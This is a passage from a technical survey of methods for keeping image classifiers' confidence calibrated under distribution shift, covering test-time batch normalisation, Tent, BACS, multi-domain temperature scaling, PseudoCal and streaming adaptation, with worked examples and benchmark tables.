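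For small batches, Schneider and colleagues blended the two sources of statistics. With n test pictures, their mean is

μ = [N ÷ (N + n)] × training mean + [n ÷ (N + n)] × test mean,

and the variance follows the same formula. N acts as a number of imaginary training pictures in the batch. They scored the results by mean corruption error, which expresses a network's error rate relative to that of AlexNet, an older network. With N = 16, even a single test picture lowered it from 76.7% to 71.4%. With N = 0, it took about 8 pictures to beat the unadapted network, and the error levelled off near 62% after 16 to 32.

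### Natural shifts and large pre-training

The method assumes that a shift mainly changes the mean and variance of each channel. Blur and noise fit this assumption because they alter the texture of every picture in the same way, but other shifts do not. On ImageNet-V2, the newly collected test set, the saved averages were still appropriate, and using the batch's own statistics only added random error. Accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.3% and the Brier score got worse. ECE improved from 0.085 to 0.065 for a single network but rose from 0.020 to 0.026 for an ensemble. On ImageNet-A, which contains real photographs that people selected because classifiers fail on them, ECE fell from 0.407 to 0.290, but accuracy was below 2%, so the improvement is of little use.

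Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, made the method fail by replacing the outer part of each picture with a black border that left a quarter of the area visible. The border lowers the channel's mean, and correcting for this distorts the visible part, which had not changed. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.0% with the saved averages to 52.5% with new ones, and on a smaller version of ImageNet it fell from 22.6% to 11.8%. The labels and their frequencies were the same as before, so the method can fail even when the only change is covariate shift.

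Adapting to each batch did not help networks pre-trained on very large collections of pictures either. Nado and colleagues found that it worsened both the accuracy and the calibration of a network trained on 300 million extra pictures. Schneider and colleagues found that it raised the mean corruption error of the largest of their networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures from 45.7% to 47.3%. This is probably because such collections already contain blurred and badly lit pictures, so the averages saved during training cover them.

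### Tent

Recomputing the mean and variance leaves the learned parts of the network alone. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, a different team from the one behind TransCal, went on to train the network on the test batch. Training needs a loss, and without labels they used the entropy of the predictions,

H = − Σ p(class) × log p(class),

which is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and largest when it spreads the probability evenly. They chose it because predictions with low entropy are more often right, and because stronger corruption raises entropy.

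Tent computes the normalisation statistics from the current batch, makes its predictions, and then takes one gradient step that lowers their average entropy. The step takes effect from the next batch. For stability, it changes only the scales γ and shifts β of the normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. In the paper's tests, updating all the parameters never improved on the unadapted network.

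A simple example shows how a network can become more accurate by becoming more certain. Suppose two equally common classes have typical logits of 3 and −3, a corruption subtracts 1 from every logit, giving 2 and −4, and the only adjustable parameter is a shift added to all logits. Lowering the entropy of the first class raises the shift by 0.21 per step, while lowering that of the second reduces it by only 0.07, because predictions that are already certain have little entropy left to lose. The average step is 0.07 upwards, and the two effects cancel only when the classes are back at 3 and −3. Borderline pictures of the first class, which the corruption had pushed just below zero, then move back above zero and are classified correctly again.

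Tent was more accurate than new statistics alone on all three corrupted sets. At the strongest corruption, its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 14.3%, compared with 17.3% for new statistics and 40.8% for the unadapted network. On CIFAR-100 the three figures were 37.3%, 42.6% and 67.2%. On ImageNet-C, Tent's error rate averaged 44.0% over all corruption levels, compared with 49.9% for new statistics. Tent also beat two unsupervised domain adaptation methods on the CIFAR sets, although those methods also used the source data. Wang and colleagues checked whether the gain was limited to the pictures used for adaptation, which the calibration papers of 2020 had not done. When they adapted on one set of corrupted pictures and tested on another of the same kind, the error differed by less than 0.1 percentage points from the error after adapting on the test pictures themselves.

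Tent did not help on ImageNet-V2, and on the hard transfer from handwritten digits (MNIST) to house numbers (SVHN) it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Many later methods refine Tent's objective, according to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024). One of them, EATA, skips inputs with high-entropy predictions because adapting to them can reduce accuracy.

### Why minimising entropy inflates confidence

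Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and only remarked that their loss might interact with calibration. A two-class network shows how. Let z be the logit and p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) the probability of the first class. The derivative of the entropy with respect to p is log[(1 − p) ÷ p], which equals −z, and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). The chain rule gives

dH/dz = −z × p(1 − p),

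so a gradient step of size 1 that lowers the entropy adds z × p(1 − p) to the logit. This amount always has the same sign as z and moves the prediction further from 50%. Starting from z = 1, where the confidence is 0.731, one step adds 1 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 and raises the confidence to 0.768. After ten steps it is 0.95. No information about the label has come in, so if the network was right on 73% of such inputs before, it is still right on 73% of them.

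A real network can't move each input's logit separately, because all the inputs share the same parameters, but scaling all the logits together leads to the same problem. Multiplying every logit by a larger scale s lowers the entropy of every prediction except one at exactly 50%. The scale is the inverse of a temperature, so minimising entropy over s is temperature scaling with a temperature that keeps falling. Ordinary temperature scaling avoids this because it uses labels, which give confident wrong answers a high loss, while entropy doesn't penalise them. In the earlier example, where every picture has a confidence of 0.9 but only 58% of the predictions on the target are right, minimising entropy would raise the confidence above 0.9.

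Whether calibration gets worse in practice depends on how much accuracy improves. Zhou and Levine ran Tent for different lengths of time on CIFAR-100 at the strongest corruption level. The last column shows the networks' average confidence, calculated as accuracy plus ECE. This calculation is correct if the networks are overconfident in every bin, which seems likely here.

| Adaptation | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Implied average confidence (%) |
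|---|---|---|---|
| New statistics only | 57.6 | 0.238 | 81 |
| Tent, one pass through the data | 62.5 | 0.228 | 85 |
| Tent, five passes | 63.5 | 0.259 | 89 |

In the first pass, accuracy rose slightly faster than confidence, so the ECE fell. The next four passes added one point of accuracy and about four points of confidence. A user without labels would see only the rising confidence, which looks like progress.

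### BACS

Zhou and Levine proposed Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift (BACS) to keep the accuracy gained from adaptation without the overconfidence. An ordinary Bayesian classifier learns nothing about its weights from unlabelled inputs, so BACS adds the assumption that most inputs have one clear label.

Someone who uses a program that separates cars from bicycles, for example, will mostly show it pictures of one or the other. BACS builds this assumption into the prior through the entropy of the predictions:

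prior(θ) ∝ μ(θ) × exp(−a × average entropy on the test inputs),

where μ(θ) is an ordinary prior and the number a determines how strongly the assumption counts. With the labelled examples included, the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

log μ(θ) + Σ log P(label | input, θ) − a × average entropy on the test inputs.

The last term is Tent's objective, so this justifies entropy minimisation only where the assumption holds. The assumption is reasonable for photographs of everyday objects but not for predicting whether a cancer patient will die, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

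The first two terms depend on the training data, which a deployed network may no longer have. BACS replaces them with a summary made during training. In the last part of training, a procedure called SWAG records how each weight fluctuates and stores its mean and variance, which together define a Gaussian approximation q(θ) of the posterior. During deployment, BACS maximises

log q(θ) − a × average entropy on the test inputs.

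The first term pulls each weight towards its mean. The pull is stronger for weights with a small variance, which the training data determine closely. This lets BACS adapt the whole network, whereas Tent adapts only 1% of it. When Zhou and Levine removed this term and still adapted the whole network, accuracy fell to nearly zero on many of the ImageNet corruptions.

A single adapted network is still overconfident, because the objective rewards certainty. BACS therefore adapts each network in a deep ensemble of ten and averages their probabilities. If seven of them give "cat" a probability of 0.98 and the other three give it 0.02, the average is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.69. The disagreement lowers the confidence even though each network is almost certain. This works only if the networks make different mistakes, because if all ten adapt towards the same wrong answer, the average remains confident.

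### How BACS compares with simpler methods

The table gives accuracy in per cent, followed by ECE, for one pass of adaptation. The CIFAR results are for the strongest level of corruption, and the ImageNet-C results are averages over all levels. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified images from STL-10, another set of photographs, and networks trained on SVHN classified the MNIST digits.

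| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | STL-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, unadapted | 59.9 / 0.249 | 35.7 / 0.388 | 41.8 / 0.064 | 36.4 / 0.057 | 82.4 / 0.119 | 77.0 / 0.129 |
| One network, new statistics | 82.4 / 0.120 | 57.6 / 0.238 | 51.5 / 0.171 | 38.1 / 0.097 | 83.7 / 0.115 | 73.4 / 0.188 |
| One network, Tent | 84.3 / 0.112 | 62.5 / 0.228 | 57.1 / 0.034 | 41.1 / 0.027 | 84.1 / 0.122 | 77.2 / 0.161 |
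| Ensemble, unadapted | 61.7 / 0.168 | 38.7 / 0.246 | 46.0 / 0.073 | 40.4 / 0.023 | 84.0 / 0.066 | 79.5 / 0.039 |
| Ensemble, new statistics | 86.0 / 0.032 | 64.2 / 0.052 | 58.3 / 0.259 | 42.8 / 0.170 | 85.4 / 0.059 | 76.8 / 0.079 |
| Ensemble, Tent | 87.3 / 0.029 | 67.8 / 0.059 | 62.4 / 0.101 | 45.8 / 0.103 | 85.1 / 0.068 | 79.5 / 0.093 |
| BACS | 87.8 / 0.030 | 68.3 / 0.065 | 63.0 / 0.083 | 47.3 / 0.043 | 85.5 / 0.061 | 84.1 / 0.056 |

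BACS had the highest accuracy and the best Brier score on all six data sets, but it did not have the lowest ECE on any of them. Much of its improvement in Brier score therefore comes from higher accuracy. On the two CIFAR sets, averaging accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. An ensemble with new statistics but without entropy minimisation was about as well calibrated as BACS.

On ImageNet-C, new statistics made calibration worse, and averaging made it worse still. Nado and colleagues had also found a higher ECE there for ensembles with new statistics and attributed it to their choice of bins. That explanation fits less well here, because Zhou and Levine used a different kind of bin, with an equal number of predictions in each. Underconfidence explains the results better. An averaged prediction can't be more confident than its members are on average, and averaging raised accuracy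 by seven points, so it should have reduced any overconfidence, yet the ECE rose from 0.171 to 0.259. If the networks were indeed underconfident, Tent would have helped by accident, because it raises confidence. That would explain why a single network with Tent had the lowest ECE of all on ImageNet-C. Raising confidence does harm when the network is already overconfident, and without labels it is hard to know which is the case.

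The figures in the table also required the whole test set in advance, because BACS went through all the test inputs once to adapt and again to predict. In this form it is as transductive as the 2020 methods. Zhou and Levine also tested an online version, which predicts each batch as it arrives. On the two CIFAR sets, it lost at most one percentage point of accuracy and its ECE was no worse. On ImageNet-C, accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 61.8%, but ECE rose from 0.083 to 0.150, about twice that of the unadapted ensemble.

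When there is no shift, adaptation slightly worsens calibration. On clean CIFAR-100 images, BACS had an ECE of 0.051, compared with 0.043 for the unadapted ensemble, with equal accuracy. Large shifts are riskier. On the strongest contrast corruption of ImageNet, the accuracy of BACS was close to zero. On the transfer to MNIST, the stored posterior term kept the network's weights too close to their old values. Without that term, accuracy rose to 87.3% after one pass and 93.0% after ten, and the ECE fell to 0.024. The same term prevents collapse on ImageNet, and how strongly to apply it has to be decided before anyone has labels from the new data. For ImageNet, Zhou and Levine chose the strength using four other kinds of corruption.

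### What the methods need from training and from the batch

None of these methods estimates a density ratio, so none needs the source examples after training. Prediction-time batch normalisation and Tent need only a trained network with suitable normalisation layers. BACS needs ten networks, each with a mean and a variance for every weight, which takes twenty times the storage of one network. SWAG collects the variances during training, so a hospital that buys an ordinary finished network can't add BACS to it afterwards.

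The batch has to represent the shifted distribution, including its mixture of classes. Burns and Steinhardt give an example with a single feature, which is normally distributed with variance 1 around −2 for one class and 2 for the other. With equal classes the overall mean is 0, and a classifier that checks whether the feature is negative is wrong on 2.3% of cases. If seven eighths of an otherwise unchanged batch belong to the first class, the mean is −1.5, and normalising it to 0 moves the first class from −2 to −0.5. The classifier is then wrong on 31% of that class and 27% of the batch. If its probabilities were exact for equal classes, its average confidence is now about 0.90, but its accuracy is 0.73. Normalising the variance as well would raise the confidence further.

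If the batch holds only one class, its mean moves to the decision boundary, and the classifier does no better than guessing. In an experiment on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell below 50% when they all came from one class. Keeping the saved averages in the last 16 of the 37 normalisation layers prevented most of this drop, because early layers respond to texture and colour, while late ones respond to the class.

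Tent can also make a network assign every input to the same class. In the example with logits of 2 and −4, the two classes counterbalanced each other. If the batch contains only the first class, every step pushes the shared shift upwards, and after enough batches the network assigns inputs from the second class to the first as well. A network that gives every input the same class with complete certainty has zero entropy, which is the lowest value Tent's objective can take. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, tested Tent on ImageNet at the strongest level of corruption, where an unadapted 50-layer ResNet with batch normalisation classified 18.0% of the pictures correctly. Tent's accuracy was 2.1% when the pictures arrived sorted by class, and 2.3% when 15 kinds of corruption were mixed together.

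With one picture per batch, the accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance for a thousand classes. A layer can still average over the many positions in one picture, but normalising with that average removes information about the picture itself, such as how strongly a feature occurs in it. In a layer without positions, as in a network for advertising data, the mean of one input is the input itself, so every normalised value is zero and all inputs get the same prediction. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) tested batches of 1 to 2,048 on shifts that occur naturally over time. At the smallest sizes, methods based on batch statistics also fell to nearly random guessing on satellite images.

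Layer normalisation, which vision transformers use, avoids part of the problem because it computes its statistics from each input separately. Prediction-time batch normalisation has nothing to adjust in such a network, but Tent can still train the scales and shifts. In tests by Niu and colleagues, Tent raised a vision transformer's average accuracy from 29.9% to 47.7% when processing one picture at a time. Accuracy collapsed in some cases, however, falling from 6.7% to 1.0% on one kind of noise.

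## 2021 to 2024: calibrating without the target data or without the source data

The calibration methods of 2020 compared labelled source data with unlabelled target inputs, so they needed both at once. From 2021, some researchers tried to prepare a classifier for shifts that had not yet happened, without any target inputs, while others used target inputs without the source data. Unlike Tent and BACS, most of these methods leave the network unchanged and correct only its confidence.

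### Temperatures from several labelled domains

A domain is a set of examples from one setting, such as one hospital or one style of picture. Gong and colleagues trained a classifier on one domain and calibrated it on several others, so that a later target domain would be more likely to resemble part of the calibration data.

The simplest version pools the calibration domains and fits one temperature. A second version sorts the calibration pictures into eight or nine clusters by their features, fits a temperature to each cluster, and gives each new picture the temperature of the cluster with the nearest centre. A third uses the clusters as training examples for a linear regression that predicts a temperature from a picture's features.

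The theory behind this limits how far the average loss on the calibration data can be from the average loss on the target. Under covariate shift,

|calibration loss − target loss| ≤ √(variance of w × average squared loss on the calibration data),

where w is the density ratio between the target and the calibration data. In the example of easy and hard pictures, w is 0.25 for easy source pictures and 4 for hard ones, and its variance is 0.8 × 0.75² + 0.2 × 3² = 2.25. Suppose the calibration domains together contain equal numbers of easy and hard pictures. Then w is 0.4 and 1.6, and the variance falls to 0.36. Temperature scaling on this pool gives a confidence of 0.70, which is 0.12 above the target accuracy of 0.58, whereas the source alone gives an error of 0.24. If the features separate easy pictures from hard ones, the clusters do better still, because they give easy pictures a confidence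 of 0.9 and hard ones 0.5, which is correct for any mixture.

The bound explains why extra domains can help, but a developer can't use it to predict whether a particular domain will, because calculating the variance requires target inputs. Adding a domain unlike the target can increase the variance.

The tests used Office-Home and DomainNet. The Office-Home tests used one style for training, two for calibration and one as the target. DomainNet has 345 kinds of object in six styles. The table gives average ECE in per cent.

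| Calibration | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.66 | 16.99 |
| Temperature scaling on the source | 10.45 | 16.93 |
| One temperature for all calibration domains | 6.80 | 7.83 |
| Nearest cluster | 6.98 | 6.44 |
| Regression | 6.94 | 9.34 |
| Average of the three methods | 6.53 | 6.66 |
| Oracle | 3.94 | 2.00 |

Gong and colleagues' abstract reports that their method lowers ECE on Office-Home by 8.86 percentage points compared with methods built for domain adaptation. This is the difference between their average of 6.53 and TransCal's 15.39. It is weak evidence about the calibration methods, because they copied TransCal's figures from the original paper, which used different networks. Their own networks had an ECE of only 8.66 with no correction, far below 15.39. Their method's ECE is 3.25 points lower than the published figures for Pampari and Ermon's weighted temperature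 scaling. On the same networks, it is 3.92 points lower than with source temperature scaling and 2.13 points lower than with no correction.

Gong and colleagues also calculated how much of the gap between source temperature scaling and oracle calibration each method closed, using each paper's own figures for both. Their method closed 60% of the gap and TransCal closed 25%. This comparison is fairer, but it is still between different networks. The DomainNet result is more convincing because the error fell by about 10 points on networks that were initially badly calibrated.

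The extra domains did not always help. For classifiers trained on product pictures and used on ordinary photographs, the ECE was 4.59% without correction and 10.83% with a single temperature from the calibration domains. When ordinary photographs were the target, no version improved on the uncorrected networks on average across the three sources. On both data sets, errors were lowest for styles of intermediate realism and higher at the two extremes, where the remaining styles all lie to one side. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), a follow-up to this approach, derives a similar condition, guaranteeing good results only if the new domain resembles a mixture of the old ones.

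### Being calibrated on every domain separately

A classifier can be calibrated on data pooled from several domains but miscalibrated within each one. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, describe a classifier that gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of these patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the classifier may rely on a feature whose relationship to the illness varies between hospitals.

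Suppose a shadow on the lung gives the right diagnosis for 75% of patients at every hospital. Technicians also put marks on the X-rays, and a mark gives the right diagnosis for 90% of patients at one hospital and 80% at another. A classifier that uses only the mark, with a confidence of 0.85, is calibrated on the combined data from these two hospitals and more accurate there than one that uses only the shadow. But it is underconfident at the first hospital and overconfident at the second. At a third, where the mark is right for 10% of patients, its confidence is still 0.85. A classifier that uses only the shadow, with a confidence of 0.75, is calibrated at all three.

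Wald and colleagues call a classifier f invariant if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = α, domain) is the same in every training domain, for every output α.

A classifier that is calibrated on each domain separately meets this condition, because the probability is then always α. Conversely, a single correction can calibrate an invariant classifier on all the training domains.

A model that is calibrated on each domain is also calibrated on any mixture of those domains. If, in every domain, 80% of the predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right, then 80% of them are right in the mixture too. This gives some protection when familiar conditions become more or less common in a data stream.

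Carrying calibration over to a new domain requires stronger assumptions. Wald and colleagues studied linear classifiers with normally distributed features, d of which are spurious, meaning that their relation to the label varies by domain. They proved that a classifier calibrated on more than 2d domains must give the spurious features zero weight, unless the domains are related in some exceptional way. The classifier is then calibrated on every other domain of the same kind. This is because each domain imposes a condition on the weights, and a classifier that uses spurious features can't satisfy so many at once.

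With 100 spurious features, the theorem requires more than 200 domains, each with unlimited data. It also assumes that each class has the same frequency in every domain, which would exclude a move from a clinic to a screening programme. Wald and colleagues present the result as motivation rather than as a full justification for using the method with neural networks.

Wald et al. (2021) tried two ways to improve calibration across domains. The first is isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with a value from a fitted step function that never decreases. They chose the function that minimises the squared error on the worst domain. The second, CLOvE, retrains the network's top layers with a penalty for calibration error in each domain. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital not used in training, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 71.2% with isotonic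 regression and to 75.8% with CLOvE. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst new region rose from 32.6% to 37.2% with isotonic regression and to 44.2% with CLOvE.

These gains are substantial, but the main results measure accuracy, not calibration, in the new domains. Part of the gain on Camelyon17 may also come simply from moving the score at which the prediction changes from one class to the other, which isotonic regression can do on a two-class problem. Ordinary isotonic regression on the pooled domains did just as well as the version for the worst domain (71.2%).

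### Creating the shifts artificially

A developer who has only one labelled domain can make harder versions of it. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) added random pixel noise to the validation images at ten strengths, kept the original labels, and fitted ordinary calibration methods to the result. They searched for strengths that make accuracy fall in equal steps from its level on clean images to chance. For a ten-class network with a clean accuracy of 91%, the steps are 91%, 82%, 73% and so on down to 10%.

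Tomani and colleagues chose noise because nobody knows the direction of a future shift, and because many small random changes add up to something like Gaussian noise. This argument is weak for a rotation or a new background, which changes many pixels together. But the noisy images don't have to look like the shifted ones, because a post-hoc calibrator receives only the network's outputs. It is enough if predictions with the same outputs are right equally often on both sets of images.

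They tested eleven networks on kinds of perturbation not used in fitting, such as rotation and zoom for CIFAR-10 and the usual corruptions for ImageNet. The table gives ECE for five of them. Each value covers ten perturbation strengths together, starting from no perturbation.

| Data and network | No correction | Temperature, clean | Temperature, noisy | Isotonic, clean | Isotonic, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
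| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.088 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.101 |

Noise improved isotonic regression on all eleven networks and temperature scaling on nine. For VGG19 on ImageNet, it doubled the error of temperature scaling.

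The pooled figures make the method look somewhat better than it may be in use, because the test sets, like the noisy validation set, range from clean pictures to very hard ones, while a deployed classifier may face only one level of difficulty. On clean ImageNet pictures, temperature scaling fitted to the noisy set left the classifier about as badly calibrated as no correction did. This is expected, because the single temperature is fitted to pictures on which average accuracy (about 50% in the ten-class example) is far lower than on clean ones. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024) likewise reports that the noise can worsen a network's calibration when there is no shift. Isotonic regression kept its calibration on clean pictures because it can correct high and low confidences by different amounts. However, it can change the predicted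 class, and it reduced accuracy considerably when the validation set was small.

Tomani and colleagues also tested a ResNet50 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects from unusual viewpoints and against new backgrounds. The noisy validation set improved every calibration method on these photographs. This is better evidence than the results on artificial perturbations, but it comes from only one network.

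### Later tests on natural shifts

In 2025 Roschewitz and colleagues compared ten post-hoc methods on their eight tasks with natural shifts. Methods designed for shifted data were not necessarily better than simpler ones. The ten included density-aware calibration, a later method by Tomani and colleagues that adjusts the temperature for each input according to how far its features are from those of familiar inputs.

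For single networks, the most effective change was to add a small number of texture images, unrelated to the X-rays or animals the networks classified, to the calibration set. This helped with every post-hoc method tested. Like the noise, the textures give the calibrator examples on which the network ought to be uncertain. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on unshifted data. For ensembles, adding the textures worsened this trade-off, and calibrating each network before averaging worked best.

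Roschewitz and colleagues criticised both earlier approaches. They argued that random changes to the validation images help only as far as those changes capture the real shift, and that it is highly impractical to assume developers have several domains that reliably capture it.

*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) instead changes training so that networks rely on features that stay the same across domains, and it uses no target data. It reports an ECE of 2.36% on Camelyon17, the lowest of the methods compared, and competitive results on two other natural shifts. AugMix, which trains on heavily altered images, did well on artificial corruptions but poorly on the natural shifts.

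### PseudoCal

When target inputs are available but the source data are not, calibration has to rely on those inputs and the network. According to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), even when the source data are available, calibration based on source accuracy tends to leave a network overconfident on the target, because the network usually remains more accurate on the source after domain adaptation.

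Hu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-Calibration*, proposed PseudoCal, which makes a labelled calibration set out of the unlabelled target inputs. Hu and colleagues had presented an earlier version at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on the target pictures and record the class it predicts for each, called the pseudo-label.
2. Take two pictures with different pseudo-labels and blend them pixel by pixel, 65% of one and 35% of the other.
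3. Give the blend the pseudo-label of the 65% picture, and run the network on it. The prediction counts as right if it matches this label and wrong if it doesn't.
4. Repeat this for many pairs, and fit a temperature to the blends in the usual way.

Blending is needed because it produces errors. Without it, every prediction would match its own pseudo-label, and the fitted temperature would push the network's confidence close to 100%. Suppose a network classifies pictures by whether a single number is positive or negative, and blending two pictures averages their numbers with the same weights. If the 35% picture is at −2 and the 65% picture is at 2, the blend is at 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 2 = 0.6, and the prediction still matches the 65% picture's pseudo-label. If the 65% picture is at 1 instead, the blend is at −0.05, so the prediction no longer matches and counts as an error.

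Pictures close to the boundary between the classes therefore produce most of the errors. Hu and colleagues assume that pictures of the same class form groups with few pictures in between (the cluster assumption). If so, predictions near the boundary are most likely to be wrong in reality too, and the errors on the blends should resemble the real errors.

Temperature scaling doesn't need the individual errors to match. One can split its loss into two parts:

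total loss = loss on correct predictions + loss on wrong predictions.

A lower temperature reduces the first part by making correct predictions more confident, while a higher one reduces the second by making wrong predictions less confident. Hu and colleagues infer that two sets with similar numbers of correct and wrong predictions should have similar best temperatures, but this also requires similar logits. For example, if a two-class network is right on 73% of both sets, but its logits are 2 on one and 1 on the other, the best temperatures are 2 and 1. The method therefore needs the numbers of correct and wrong predictions to be similar at each level of confidence, as they were in the case Hu and colleagues plotted.

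The number of errors also depends on the blending ratio. In the example above, a ratio of 0.65 (65 to 35) produces an error for every picture between 0 and 1.08, while a ratio of 0.8 produces errors only for those between 0 and 0.5. The unlabelled pictures don't determine which ratio gives a realistic number of errors. Hu and colleagues found that ratios between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best on their benchmarks and used 0.65 throughout.

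### Results against methods that use the source

The main tests applied PseudoCal to networks trained with six methods of unsupervised domain adaptation. The table gives average ECE in per cent.

| Calibration | Office-Home | Office-31 | VisDA | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.05 | 11.28 | 16.15 | 12.60 |
| Temperature scaling on the source | 9.53 | 10.28 | 12.72 | 9.23 |
| Method of Park and colleagues | 17.09 | 15.43 | 13.84 | 8.76 |
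| TransCal | 10.30 | 7.04 | 7.23 | 17.72 |
| Ensemble | 13.21 | 8.23 | 14.02 | 10.00 |
| PseudoCal | 5.20 | 5.16 | 4.46 | 2.81 |
| Oracle | 2.21 | 2.47 | 1.06 | 1.25 |

PseudoCal had the lowest average ECE on all four data sets, although it used no labelled data. It also did best when some source classes were missing from the target, with an average ECE of 6.22%, compared with 11.88% for TransCal and 19.20% for the method of Park and colleagues. Importance weighting under covariate shift does not account for such changes in class frequencies.

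PseudoCal did not always give the lowest calibration error. The adaptation method BNM produced very overconfident networks on DomainNet, with an ECE of 24.33%, which TransCal reduced to 5.89% and PseudoCal to 7.08%. PseudoCal can also worsen the calibration of a network that is already fairly well calibrated. On transfers to the DSLR pictures of Office-31, it raised the ECE of one group of networks from 4.59% to 6.64%.

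Another experiment confirmed that blending across classes matters. Hu and colleagues took a network that had been adapted without source data to ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of ImageNet objects. Its ECE was 34.71% without correction. PseudoCal lowered it to 8.42%, while plain pseudo-labels raised it to 65.70% and blending only pictures with the same pseudo-label raised it to 45.54%.

### When the pseudo-labels are poor

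PseudoCal measures how often a prediction survives blending, and a stable prediction can still be wrong. Hu and colleagues applied the method to a network at several points during its adaptation to the clip art in Office-Home:

| Training steps | Accuracy (%) | ECE, no correction (%) | ECE, PseudoCal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 21.51 | 73.91 |
| 5 | 4.28 | 11.11 | 46.06 |
| 10 | 11.25 | 7.71 | 34.91 |
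| 50 | 37.25 | 11.74 | 6.01 |
| 500 | 45.73 | 21.48 | 2.87 |

After one step, the corrected network's average confidence must have been about 76%, although only 2% of its predictions were right. The blends had evidently kept their labels most of the time, so the fitted temperature suited an accurate network.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the method fails when accuracy is below about 15%, but these results include no network with an accuracy between 11% and 37%. In another of their tests, a network adapted to the sketches using only the source network's predictions had an accuracy of 22%. PseudoCal reduced its ECE from 58.85% to 47.76%, compared with 5.90% for oracle calibration. The limit therefore depends on more than accuracy, since PseudoCal calibrated the other network on the same sketches fairly well even though its accuracy was only 34%. A user without target labels can't measure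 accuracy, so they can't check whether the network is good enough for the method.

The impossibility results for unlabelled data also apply to PseudoCal. It relies on the cluster assumption instead of covariate shift, and neither can be verified without labels.

*Expectation Consistency Loss*, from 2026, criticises PseudoCal for depending on how closely the blends resemble the real target. It proves that, under covariate shift, calibration carries over from source to target if and only if inputs with the same predicted probabilities have the same average true probability of each class in both. In the example of easy and hard pictures, those averages are 0.82 and 0.58 for the predicted class, so calibration fails. The method trains the network to reduce such differences. This again requires the source data, as well as an extra classifier, trained on source labels, to estimate the true probabilities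 on the target. If this classifier is wrong about the target, the correction will be wrong too.

### Choosing between them

The two approaches suit different users. A company that has labelled X-rays from several hospitals can calibrate a classifier on all of them before it knows who will buy it. A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually can't do this, but it can run PseudoCal on its own unlabelled X-rays, using only the classifier's predictions. Hu and colleagues did not compare PseudoCal with the methods of Gong and colleagues or Tomani and colleagues, so we can't tell from their results which works better for someone who could use either.

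Calibrating in advance fails when the shift is unlike anything in the calibration domains. If those domains contain only daytime photographs, the method of Gong and colleagues still assigns each night photograph to the nearest cluster, whose temperature may be wrong for it. PseudoCal can use night photographs as soon as someone has collected them, but it will leave the classifier overconfident if the classifier makes stable mistakes on them.

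PseudoCal also needs a collection of target inputs before it can correct any confidence, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may work poorly with a single small batch. Like the temperatures of the 2020 methods, its temperature is fixed once fitted and goes out of date when the mixture of inputs changes. Refitting takes less work than with importance weighting, because it requires only another pass through recent inputs, with no discriminator or source data.

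## 2021 to 2026: keeping confidence calibrated on a changing stream

A camera on a moving car may leave a tunnel before it has taken enough pictures there to refit even PseudoCal. Most methods for such a changing stream use only the unlabelled inputs. Others use the correct answers, which in some applications become known soon after each prediction.

### Why a stream is harder than a batch

Calibration can change along a stream even if the network stays the same. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran a fixed classifier on 15 kinds of corruption, one after another. The ECE was about 20% on both the first and last thousand pictures, but the two reliability diagrams had markedly different shapes. A correction fitted to the first thousand would therefore not suit the last.

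Neighbouring inputs also resemble each other. Suppose the brightness of a video has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further frame. A hundred consecutive frames give an estimate of the average brightness about as precise as five frames picked at random would. Those hundred frames may also show a single street containing only cars. Tent and other batch methods go wrong when a batch contains too few classes.

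A network that keeps adapting also trains on its own mistakes. If it predicts "car" slightly too often, training on those predictions makes "car" more likely the next time. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, tested this on corrupted ImageNet pictures with EATA, the variant of Tent that skips uncertain inputs. The same 50 of the 1,000 classes supplied most of the pictures throughout, and the learning rate was well above the level at which EATA is stable. EATA's error rate rose from 58.1% on the first pass through the pictures to 78.6% on the fifth. One of the three runs collapsed, with errors building up rapidly as the network predicted fewer and fewer classes.

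Calibration can deteriorate even when the corruption stays the same and accuracy does not collapse. Nam and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10 images with one kind of noise and found that the calibration error rose steadily to three times its initial value. This overconfidence is expected because Tent minimises the entropy of the model's predictions.

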